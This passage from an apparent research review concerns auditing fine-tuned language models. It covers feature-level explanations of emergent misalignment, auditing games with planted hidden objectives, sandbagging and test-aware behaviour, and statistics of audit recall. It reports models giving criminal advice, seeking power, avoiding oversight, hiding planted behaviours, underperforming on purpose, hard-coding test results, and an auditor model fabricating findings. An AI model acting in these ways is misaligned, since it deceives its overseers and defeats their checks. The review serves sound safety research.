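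*Weight Patching* (2026) transplants the weights of a single component, such as an attention head, and scores the component by how far it restores an internal representation that the reference model lacks. This can show where a representation comes from, but restoring half of the representation need not restore half of the behaviour.

### What happens to circuits

Fine-tuning can also change how components connect. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it had been bad at. At the start of training and at ten later checkpoints, they searched for a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. The circuits' connections changed two to three times as much as their components, which changed little. Earlier studies mostly found that fine-tuning adds a few components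 to an existing circuit, but they used tasks that the models could already do.

The circuits were nearly as faithful before training as after it, even though the model's accuracy rose sharply. Faithfulness was 78% for addition and subtraction at the start and above 80% in nearly every other case. A circuit can faithfully reproduce the behaviour of a model that gets its sums wrong, so high faithfulness before and after training doesn't show what caused the improvement.

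Part of the contrast between components and connections may arise because a component stays in a circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so random variation in the search will change the list of connections more than the list of components. Méloux and colleagues found that repeated searches of a single model can return substantially different connections. In the mathematics study, the researchers checked how stable their circuits were when the data was altered, but they did not test whether undoing the changed connections would undo the improvement. The best evidence that the changes matter is indirect. When the researchers gave more trainable capacity to the layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy improved by an average of 2.46% over the standard method.

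### Is a small location a small explanation?

Grafting only 8,500 weights produces most of the gain in accuracy, but nobody has explained what those weights do. They work only in combination with millions of others that already process language, so an explanation would have to trace their effect through all of these. The graft in the actor experiment is also larger than its two token positions suggest, because it used every fine-tuned weight in every layer at those positions. Further tests in that experiment began to separate the roles of different components. Attention had learned the form of the task, while feed-forward parts in the final layers retrieved the particular fact.

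Barez and colleagues point out that finding which parts of a model a behaviour depends on doesn't reveal how the model computes it. Conversely, an explanation can be readable even if it is spread across the whole network. The transcoders of Hu and colleagues contain about 229,000 features in 28 layers, but only a few are active at a time, and people can inspect the text that activates each one. When a language model sorted a sample of these features, it judged 48% to be about general language, 37% about technical subjects and only 8.6% about reasoning. These are percentages of features, so the reasoning features may account for much more or much less than 8.6% of the change in behaviour.

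The travel company may only need to know which weights to restore to repair its model. If restoring 8,500 weights to their old values stopped the forbidden refunds, the company could make that repair without understanding what the weights do. But it would have to test the repaired model on everything else its customers ask, because it would not know what else restoring those weights had changed.

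## How much of a specific behavioural shift do a few features account for?

For some behaviours, researchers can switch most of a shift on or off with a single feature. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank", "Start a Ponzi scheme" and "Counterfeit money".

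Several teams have published enough numbers to calculate what share of a specific behavioural shift a feature explains. The shares range from below zero to well over 100%, largely because the researchers chose their own steering strengths instead of using the strength that training had given the feature.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in two steps.

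1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can elicit misbehaviour, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and had another language model grade the answers. For the 40 most effective, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then studied the ten strongest features.

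The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get round a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. Steering with it raised the original model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. The rate was 56% to 71% in eight models fine-tuned on wrong advice, and 20% in one fine-tuned on insecure code.

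Dividing 57 by these rates gives 80% to 102% for the advice models and 285% for the code model. These ratios show how much misalignment the feature can produce, which may be far more than it did produce. For example, it can't have been responsible for 285% of the code model's shift. The ratios aren't sufficiency shares, because a sufficiency share requires giving the feature the value it has in the fine-tuned model, and the researchers instead chose the strength by its effect on coherence.

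OpenAI also reports that subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The necessity share would therefore be close to 100% in the first model and lower in the second.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence for why training activates this feature. When they steered the original model with it, the model became better at predicting the answers in every wrong-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every correct-advice dataset. Training on wrong answers can therefore reduce the model's error just by turning up the feature.

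### One share for each behaviour

The overall misalignment rate covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also graded several of these separately, on a wider set of prompts. The last column of this table divides the increase from steering by the increase from fine-tuning on subtly wrong health advice.

| Behaviour | Original model | Original model, steered | Fine-tuned model | Ratio of increases |
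|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0% | 57% | 60% | 95% |
| Power-seeking | 0% | 68% | 71% | 96% |
| Illegal recommendations | 0% | 54% | 84% | 64% |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1% | 34% | 92% | 36% |
| Hallucinating facts | 0% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Factual incorrectness | 0% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Avoiding oversight | 1% | 31% | 16% | 200% |
| Pretending to use tools | 12% | 6% | 63% | −12% |

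The feature produced none of the factual errors, although fine-tuning had raised their rate to 83%. The fine-tuning data consisted of wrong answers, so the feature may account for much of the spread to villainous behaviour but little of the tendency to give wrong answers. An auditor who saw only the first row would miss this and might conclude that she had explained nearly the whole update.

A different feature, for sarcasm and satire, raised factual incorrectness to 22%, the highest rate for any of the ten features. That rise is only 27% of the increase from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single feature produces the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

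### Adding and removing the same feature

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models and published rates for steering in both directions. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, so that features that merely reflect medicine or law would cancel out. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and counted an answer as misaligned if a grading model rated it both harmful and coherent.

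The table shows four of the features the researchers tested in Gemma 3 27B. The models trained on good advice gave no misaligned answers, while those trained on bad advice gave them 35% (medical), 25% (legal) and 27% (security) of the time. The first column of figures shows the highest misalignment rate produced by adding the feature to an aligned model, divided by the medical model's 35%. The other columns show the fraction of misalignment that disappeared when they steered the misaligned models away from the feature.

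| Feature | Added, medical | Removed, medical | Removed, legal | Removed, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 177% | 85% | 36% | 77% |
| AI colonisation briefing | 13% | 88% | 66% | 74% |
| Lethal force advocacy | 36% | 33% | 13% | 22% |
| Infidelity advice | 25% | 17% | −21% | 11% |

The harmful jailbreak persona resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. Adding it produced a misalignment rate of 62%, far higher than any fine-tuning produced. Removing it cut the rate from 35% to 5% in the medical model, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal model. The feature therefore seems to account for much more of the misalignment after the medical fine-tuning than after the legal one, although both models share the same base model.

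The feature for AI colonisation, which responds to science-fiction scenarios, produced hardly any misalignment when added. But in two of the three models, removing it suppressed more misalignment than removing the jailbreak persona feature did. An auditor who tested features only by adding them would have ranked it last of the nine that worked.

Steering away from each of the nine features separately removed between 6 and 31 of the medical model's 35 points. The nine reductions add up to 169 points, or 482% of the shift. Interactions between features could bring the total above 100%, as in the flattery example. Features that point in similar directions would also be counted more than once, and some of the suppression may be overcorrection.

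The individual figures are also imprecise. Even if all 240 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points for the medical model's 85% and 23 points for the legal model's 36%. The answers come from only eight questions and one training run, so the real uncertainty is larger. Vetter and colleagues also report the best result over several steering strengths, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

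### Features that training turns down

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour by weakening a feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is normally active at the start of every assistant response and on text that gives instructions or explanations. Turning this "assistant persona" feature back up reduced misalignment to below 1% across the misaligned models, with incoherence also below 1%.

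For a model with a misalignment rate of 60%, this would remove more than 98% of the shift. The toxic persona feature can produce about as much misalignment as the fine-tuning did, so together the two features seem to explain nearly 200% of the shift. They may be two parts of a single change, in which the model gives up one persona as it takes on another. OpenAI speculates that training any new persona works this way.

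However, many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour hardly made the original model misbehave when they were turned down. OpenAI interprets these features as protective, which would mean that losing them does harm only if something else is driving the misalignment. It may also be that they had little to do with the original change, and that a strong push towards calm, practical advice overrides what the fine-tuned model would otherwise have written.

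Vetter and colleagues found the same kind of effect in other models. Turning up a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment in the medical model from 27.5% to 1.25%, reversing 95% of the shift. A loss of politeness seems unlikely to have caused 95% of the misalignment, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously.

### Choosing features by their estimated effect

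The two-step method can only test features that pass the first step, and a feature's activation may rise a lot without affecting the behaviour. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the rank of a feature's activation change did not correlate with its steering effect. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three domains but induced a misalignment rate of only 10%. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations, which ranked between 74th and 330th, induced 36%.

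Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore replaced the first step with an estimate of each feature's effect. Their method needs only the misaligned model. They take a prompt to which it sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and estimate how much each feature contributed to the probability of each response:

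estimated contribution = −(slope of the loss along the feature's direction) × (activation along that direction − its average)

Suppose each extra unit of a feature lowers the loss on the bad response by 0.2 nats. If the feature is 3 units above its average, its estimated contribution to that response is 0.6 nats. If its estimated contribution to the good response is 0.1 nats, the difference is 0.5 nats. A feature 10 units above its average has an estimated contribution of zero if each extra unit leaves the loss unchanged. The researchers averaged these differences over 35 pairs of responses and steered with the top 100 features.

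Compared with the 100 features whose activations changed most, more of these features could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The researchers expect this advantage to grow after broader training, which changes many features irrelevant to any given behaviour.

They repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. They call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political argument. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40. They do not report how often the two misaligned models misbehaved before steering, so we can't calculate what share of each shift the feature accounts for.

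The attribution score comes closer to a necessity share than steering does, because it uses the feature's actual strength on each prompt. But it compares that strength with an average over many texts, while an auditor of an update needs to compare it with the feature's strength in the reference model. The score also assumes a constant slope between the feature's strength and the average, and it can miss a feature that has a backup.

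### Is there a shared direction?

If every fine-tuning caused misalignment through the same direction, an auditor could measure that direction's share of the behavioural shift once and reuse the result. Soligo and colleagues proposed such a direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models by averaging differences in activations, and the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical).

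Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity between directions from different datasets depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular aesthetic preferences in the same conversational format, but only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical content rewritten as code.

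They then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice:

| Ablated direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

If the original model never gave misaligned answers, the necessity share is 71% for the model's own direction and −241% for the borrowed one. Neither figure is precise, because the denominator is small. But ablating the borrowed direction more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers, so an auditor who reused a direction from another fine-tuning could make the problem worse. Li and colleagues do not report ablating random directions, a test that would show whether the increase comes from this direction or from disturbing the model in general.

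They also argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models responded more harmfully to prompts whose representations in the original model were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this.

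This is good evidence that the shift varies from prompt to prompt. Persona features could still be the cause, because fine-tuning may activate them more strongly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. The correlation also somewhat overstates the prediction's accuracy, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best.

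Work on persona vectors also relies heavily on correlations. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations under a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as evil, with its activations under one that asks for the opposite. The difference is the persona vector. The paper then correlates how far fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along this vector with how much the trait changes.

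If this correlation is 0.9 across 20 fine-tuned models, a straight line predicts 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation between them. That figure doesn't measure how much of any one model's shift the vector causes. If the training that made the models worse also moved them along the vector as a side effect, the correlation would be just as high, but restoring the vector would change nothing. Shi and colleagues likewise reserve their strongest grade of claim about a feature for evidence that an intervention changes behaviour.

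### What steering can get wrong

Interventions can also give misleading results. Steering may push a feature outside its natural range, damage the model generally, or produce the behaviour through a different mechanism from the one learned in training.

The most serious problem with the shares above is that steering can push features outside their natural range. In their first pass, Wang and colleagues added each direction at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector, and did so at every token, including those where the feature would normally be inactive. Using the values that the feature naturally takes in each model, as the definitions of the two shares require, would avoid this problem.

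A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that features might account for a smaller share of the shift at their natural strengths. They retrained a misaligned code model on correct health advice until only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level, so a model can behave well with some extra activity in that feature.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the harmful jailbreak persona feature. They had a language model write questions and answers based on these documents, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 on them. The feature ranked 65th among those that training had amplified, higher than in the three bad-advice models, where it ranked between 87th and 120th. Yet the misalignment rate reached only 10%, compared with 25% to 35% in those models. This comparison is only suggestive,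 because a feature's rank doesn't measure how much training amplified it.

To check whether steering simply damages the model, researchers can steer with random directions of the same size and test the steered model on unrelated tasks. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most. The highest misalignment rate from a random feature averaged 0.2% or less in each of three models, so a general disturbance rarely produces coherent misalignment. They don't report this control for Gemma 3, which had the most striking result, or for steering away from misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing show the typical range of random effects in both directions.

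A limit on incoherence is a weaker safeguard. It catches gibberish, but a model that answers everything with bland caution would pass and would also get a low misalignment score. The auditor should check that the steered model still answers ordinary questions well, and whether it still gives the bad medical advice it was trained on, because steering may have suppressed only the broader misbehaviour.

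Testing both shares at natural values guards against the third error. If a feature can produce misalignment but training caused it in another way, returning the feature to its reference value in the updated model won't remove the misalignment. A less demanding check is to compare several behaviours, as in the table of eight above. The model steered with the toxic persona had almost exactly the same rate of power-seeking as the fine-tuned model, but the two differed on factual errors.

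### Does a model behave better because it recognises a test?

The same problems arise when a company audits a new model before release. The model may behave better in tests than its predecessor partly because it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers can look for internal representations of this recognition, suppress them and repeat the tests. Anthropic ran such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in the model's system card, published at release, that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

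To express an increase like this as a share, the auditor has to choose which shift to divide it by. Suppose the travel company releases a corrected model that grants 10% of forbidden refunds in tests, down from 60%. When the auditor suppresses the features for recognising a test, the rate rises to 30%. She could report that test recognition accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points, or 40% of the improvement.

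She then suppresses random directions of the same size, and the rate rises to 22% on average. If the effects are additive, only 8 of the 20 points are specific to recognising a test, and the share falls to 16%. The comparison needs several random directions because some may have no effect and others may also raise the rate to 30%.

Even the 16% may be too high, because the old model may have recognised the tests just as often and granted the refunds anyway. In that case, the features' necessity share for the update would be 0%, for the same reason as in the harm-pressure example.

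The company probably cares more about how the model treats real customers. The relevant shift is then the difference between the new model's rate in tests and its rate on the same requests in live use. If it grants 45% of those requests to real customers, the shift is 35 points, and the 8 points specific to recognition account for 23% of it. The auditor can't calculate this figure from the tests alone, however carefully she chooses her controls.

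## How many of the changes in a model does an audit find?

An auditor can only calculate the explained share of a shift that she has noticed. An update may change many behaviours at once, and she may overlook some of them entirely. Two measures describe how well an audit finds changes:

recall = real changes that the audit found ÷ all real changes

precision = real changes that the audit found ÷ all changes that it reported

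Suppose that fine-tuning changed eight behaviours of the travel company's model. The auditor reports five changes, and four of them are real, so her precision is 80% and her recall is 50%. She can check her precision by running both models on new prompts to see whether each reported change appears again, but this doesn't measure her recall, because nobody has a list of the changes she missed. Recall also depends on how she counts changes. If the updated model writes shorter answers with fewer headings and lists, that could count as one change or three.

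Researchers therefore measure recall on model organisms. They plant a change, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what it is, and see whether the auditor finds it.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated the same model. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models. This result does not measure how many of the 52 beliefs each team found, and listing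 them all is harder than detecting the objective.

In another game that year, a team examined five models, two of which were deliberately doing badly on certain tests. The team had to identify those models and the tests, but it classified only one of the five models correctly.

Games like these produce few results, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit 16 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which made four versions for each behaviour.

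The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
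| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. These tools helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them. Without that second model, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

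Each model had one planted behaviour, so the success rate is the average recall. It doesn't measure precision, because a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses.

Tools that use the model's internals did less well. On models that had learned from documents and been given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, their average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone. Honesty steering did particularly badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

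A sparse autoencoder did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder's features, and in 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper model. The features had led the agent to ask about AI policy. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

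The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although all four groups had the same 14 behaviours. Recall therefore depends heavily on how researchers planted and concealed the change.

The detection rate also varies between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many scenarios, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who repeats the same audit will mostly find the same behaviours again, so she may gain more from adding a different kind.

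Training can improve the auditor too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate models that had been secretly instructed to behave in a certain way. Its audit quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. But under two early reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. To keep false alarms rare, Rosu and Wang also had to train it on models without secret instructions.

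### Agents that compare two models

AuditBench's agent has access to only one model, so it can't tell whether a behaviour is new. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has built a "diffing agent" that questions two models and looks for differences between them. It writes its own prompts, can request up to five answers at a time, and revises its hypotheses over at most ten rounds. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence that they differ. They run it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

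To test for false alarms, the team gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. A model's answers vary from run to run, and in a small sample a careless auditor can mistake this variation for a real difference. The agent's false-alarm rate was low but not zero. The travel company's auditor could run the same check by comparing the reference model with itself.

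To test recall, the team gave one copy of the model a hidden instruction, such as never to use the letter "e", that applied only when the prompt had a certain property. The agent often identified all or part of the change, but it was better at finding what had changed than when the change applied. In one test, the model switched its indentation style in Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the new indentation but not the animal trigger. Without knowing the trigger, an auditor can't tell how often a change will affect users.

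An agent that saw only one of the models usually did worse on subtle changes like this. In the indentation test, it reported not the planted change but that the model called nearly every cat and dog in its stories "Barnaby", which may well be true.

The diffing agent also found differences between released models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests about weapons or severe violence, it often added details of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. The team's spot checks confirmed differences like this one. Nobody knows how many other differences the two models have, so recall can't be calculated from these findings.

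### A planted change that three methods missed

One model organism, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, answers as if the user is a woman when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. Google DeepMind's agent didn't find this behaviour when it compared the model with the original Gemma. It did find that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to identify itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations.

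Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried two other methods on the same pair. Both compare the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts without using the two models' internals. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and a program groups similar descriptions into hypotheses. The second runs the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

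Both methods also missed the gender assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed it, and that it appeared rarely and inconsistently even on those. A better analysis of the same answers therefore probably wouldn't have helped, but Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have.

None of the three audits found the planted change, but each found real changes that the researchers had not intended. Google DeepMind blames the model organism, which it thinks fine-tuning had slightly "lobotomized". For an auditor, these side effects are changes too, so a test that counts only the planted behaviour can't show what fraction of all the changes she would find.

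The two output-only methods did better on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Both discovered that it encouraged harmful actions. Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

frequency = prompts on which either model shows the behaviour more strongly ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the predicted model shows it more strongly ÷ prompts on which either does

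The harmful-advice hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the method that used a language model to describe differences detected that the average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

The methods also found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting the answers that contained tables, which made up 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. Accuracy on new prompts is a good check on precision, but they acknowledge that their framework can't detect differences that both methods missed.

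### Looking at words the model did not write

A model's answer contains only the tokens it chose, but the model also gives a score to every other token it could have written. Kocher and colleagues compare these scores before and after fine-tuning, using ordinary web text that need not have anything to do with the training. Their method, Diff Mining, has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts.
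2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and show the auditor the most frequent ones.

They tried it on a public replication of the model with 52 false beliefs. The results included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. Mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. How many of the beliefs an audit finds therefore depends on the text the auditor chooses.

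This is one of the few tests with many planted changes in a single model, but the figure of one third counts only leads that an auditor would still have to follow up. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would still have to discover the planted belief that reward models penalise a particular kind of Kotlin code. Some words on the list may also be unrelated to any planted belief.

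### Asking the model what changed

Researchers can also get a known answer by measuring natural changes instead of planting artificial ones. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two public models. Their developers had trained these versions for many different purposes, mostly without trying to change their safety. The researchers ran each version and its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and had a language model score how far each answer complied.

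They then trained an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. The task was to classify whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The table shows their best adapter's accuracy on fine-tuned models that were not used to train it.

| Original model | Categories | Adapter | Always giving the most common label | Classifier trained on activations | Fine-tuned model without adapter |
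|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Seen in training | 73% | 65% | 66% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | New | 56% | 48% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Seen in training | 61% | 54% | 51% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | New | 52% | 51% | 47% | 32% |

Asking the fine-tuned model was less accurate than guessing at random among the three labels, which would be right a third of the time. The adapter did much better, but it beat always choosing the most common label by only 1 to 8 points. The one-point advantage, for Gemma with new categories, is misleading. The adapter scored 26 on macro-F1, which gives all three labels equal weight, while random guessing scored 31, so the adapter must have been poor at recognising the less common labels.

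The adapter could also write reports of the changes. A language model graded these for precision and for coverage, which resembles recall. The reports were better than those of the fine-tuned models without an adapter, but worse for new categories than for familiar ones. In both tasks, the question named the category, so the adapter didn't have to discover that a subject such as fraud was worth checking, which is often the hardest part of an audit.

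### Does recall carry over to natural changes?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted changes may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. But they also trained their models to hide the planted behaviour, which an ordinary update usually doesn't do.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined how a model organism's construction affects its audit. They planted one of three biases, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, in each of 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. An AI auditor received ten biased answers and could then question the model. It was best at recovering the racial bias and worst at recovering one about the patient's age. Its success was closely related to how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Audits therefore probably find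 a smaller share of the changes that a model never mentions.

More realistic model organisms were not consistently harder or easier to audit. Among those with the racial bias, a readout of activations revealed more about the bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with a gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). An auditor therefore can't estimate her recall on a real update by reducing the recall on planted changes by a fixed amount.

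Natural side effects can also appear on unexpected topics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. An auditor who knew about the training would probably test the model on food first.

A research group tested how well people can predict such side effects. It trained models to have more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured how all 24 changed. It then invited forecasts, which megasilverfist (2026) scored in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*. The best invited forecast had a rank correlation with the results of 0.36 excluding the predictions it left blank, or 0.28 counting them as forecasts of no change. The highest achievable score was about 0.85. Forecasts therefore give an auditor some idea of where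 to look, but they would miss many changes. Side effects also make recall harder to define, because one cause can produce several overlapping changes.

### How rare can a missed change be?

Without a list of all the changes, an auditor can still calculate how common a behaviour could be without appearing in her tests. If it occurs on a fraction p of prompts and she draws n prompts at random, then

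probability of missing it = (1 − p)^n

A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts has a 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random prompts. An auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, the number needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 ÷ p, where p is the probability that a random prompt produces the behaviour.

One example is rarely enough, because most of these methods look for a recurring pattern. The table shows how common a behaviour must be to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once or at least five times.

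| Random prompts | Frequency needed to appear once | Frequency needed to appear five times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.09% |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour when she sees it, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It also applies only to the population from which she drew the prompts. A thousand random messages to a general chatbot might not include any requests for a refund, so the travel company's auditor should sample from its own customers' messages. If she reads the answers to 1,000 of these and never sees the model reveal another customer's booking, she can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 0.3% of cases, which could still mean 3,000 leaks a year if customers send a million messages.

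An agent that writes its own prompts can find rare behaviours much faster than random sampling. But if it finds nothing, the auditor can't calculate a limit like this, because the agent's prompts are not a random sample of what customers write.

Detecting a small change takes a large sample even when the behaviour is common. Suppose an update raises the rate of forbidden refunds from 10% to 12%. The auditor needs about 3,800 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, if she treats the two sets of answers as independent. With the 500 requests the company used, she would probably miss it.

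An auditor may have missed many behaviours even if she has put an upper limit on how often each one occurs. If an update introduced 100 separate faults, each affecting one message in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 messages would reveal only about ten of them, so her recall would be 10% at best. Together, the 100 faults would affect about one message in 100.

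## Can an auditor state with calibrated confidence how much is explained?

An auditor who measures the share of a change that components explain also has to say how sure she is of it. Her confidence is calibrated if it matches how often her statements prove correct. If she makes 100 statements such as "these features explain 60% to 80% of the shift", each with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right.

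Checking whether an auditor's confidence is calibrated requires a true value for each explained share. Under the definition of the explained share, a checker can approximate this value by applying the same intervention to the same components on a very large number of fresh prompts and measuring the same behaviour. The auditor's statement can be checked only if it specifies the components, the intervention, the metric and the kind of prompt.

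### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, which arises because the auditor doesn't test every possible prompt. It doesn't cover the possibility that an equally defensible test would give a different figure for the share explained, or that she missed a cause she never looked for.

Suppose the travel company's auditor reports that her features explain 40% of the rise in forbidden refunds, with a 95% interval of 32% to 48%. The company's engineers later use another reasonable test, whose true value is 55%. If she repeated her own test on many fresh samples, only about 4% of her intervals would contain 55%. With more prompts in each sample, even fewer would, because the intervals would narrow around 40%.

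Running several tests gives a range of results, but not the probability that the next test's result will fall within it. The tipping radius has the same limitation, since it measures how small a change in the test could erase an effect, not how likely anyone is to make that change.

Missed causes are even harder to account for. If the auditor tested only English requests, and fine-tuning made the model grant refunds to Spanish speakers through different features, her interval could be wrong for the company's customers even if it was right for the requests she tested. The share of planted changes that audits find is only a rough guide to how often this happens.

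### The share in the medical case

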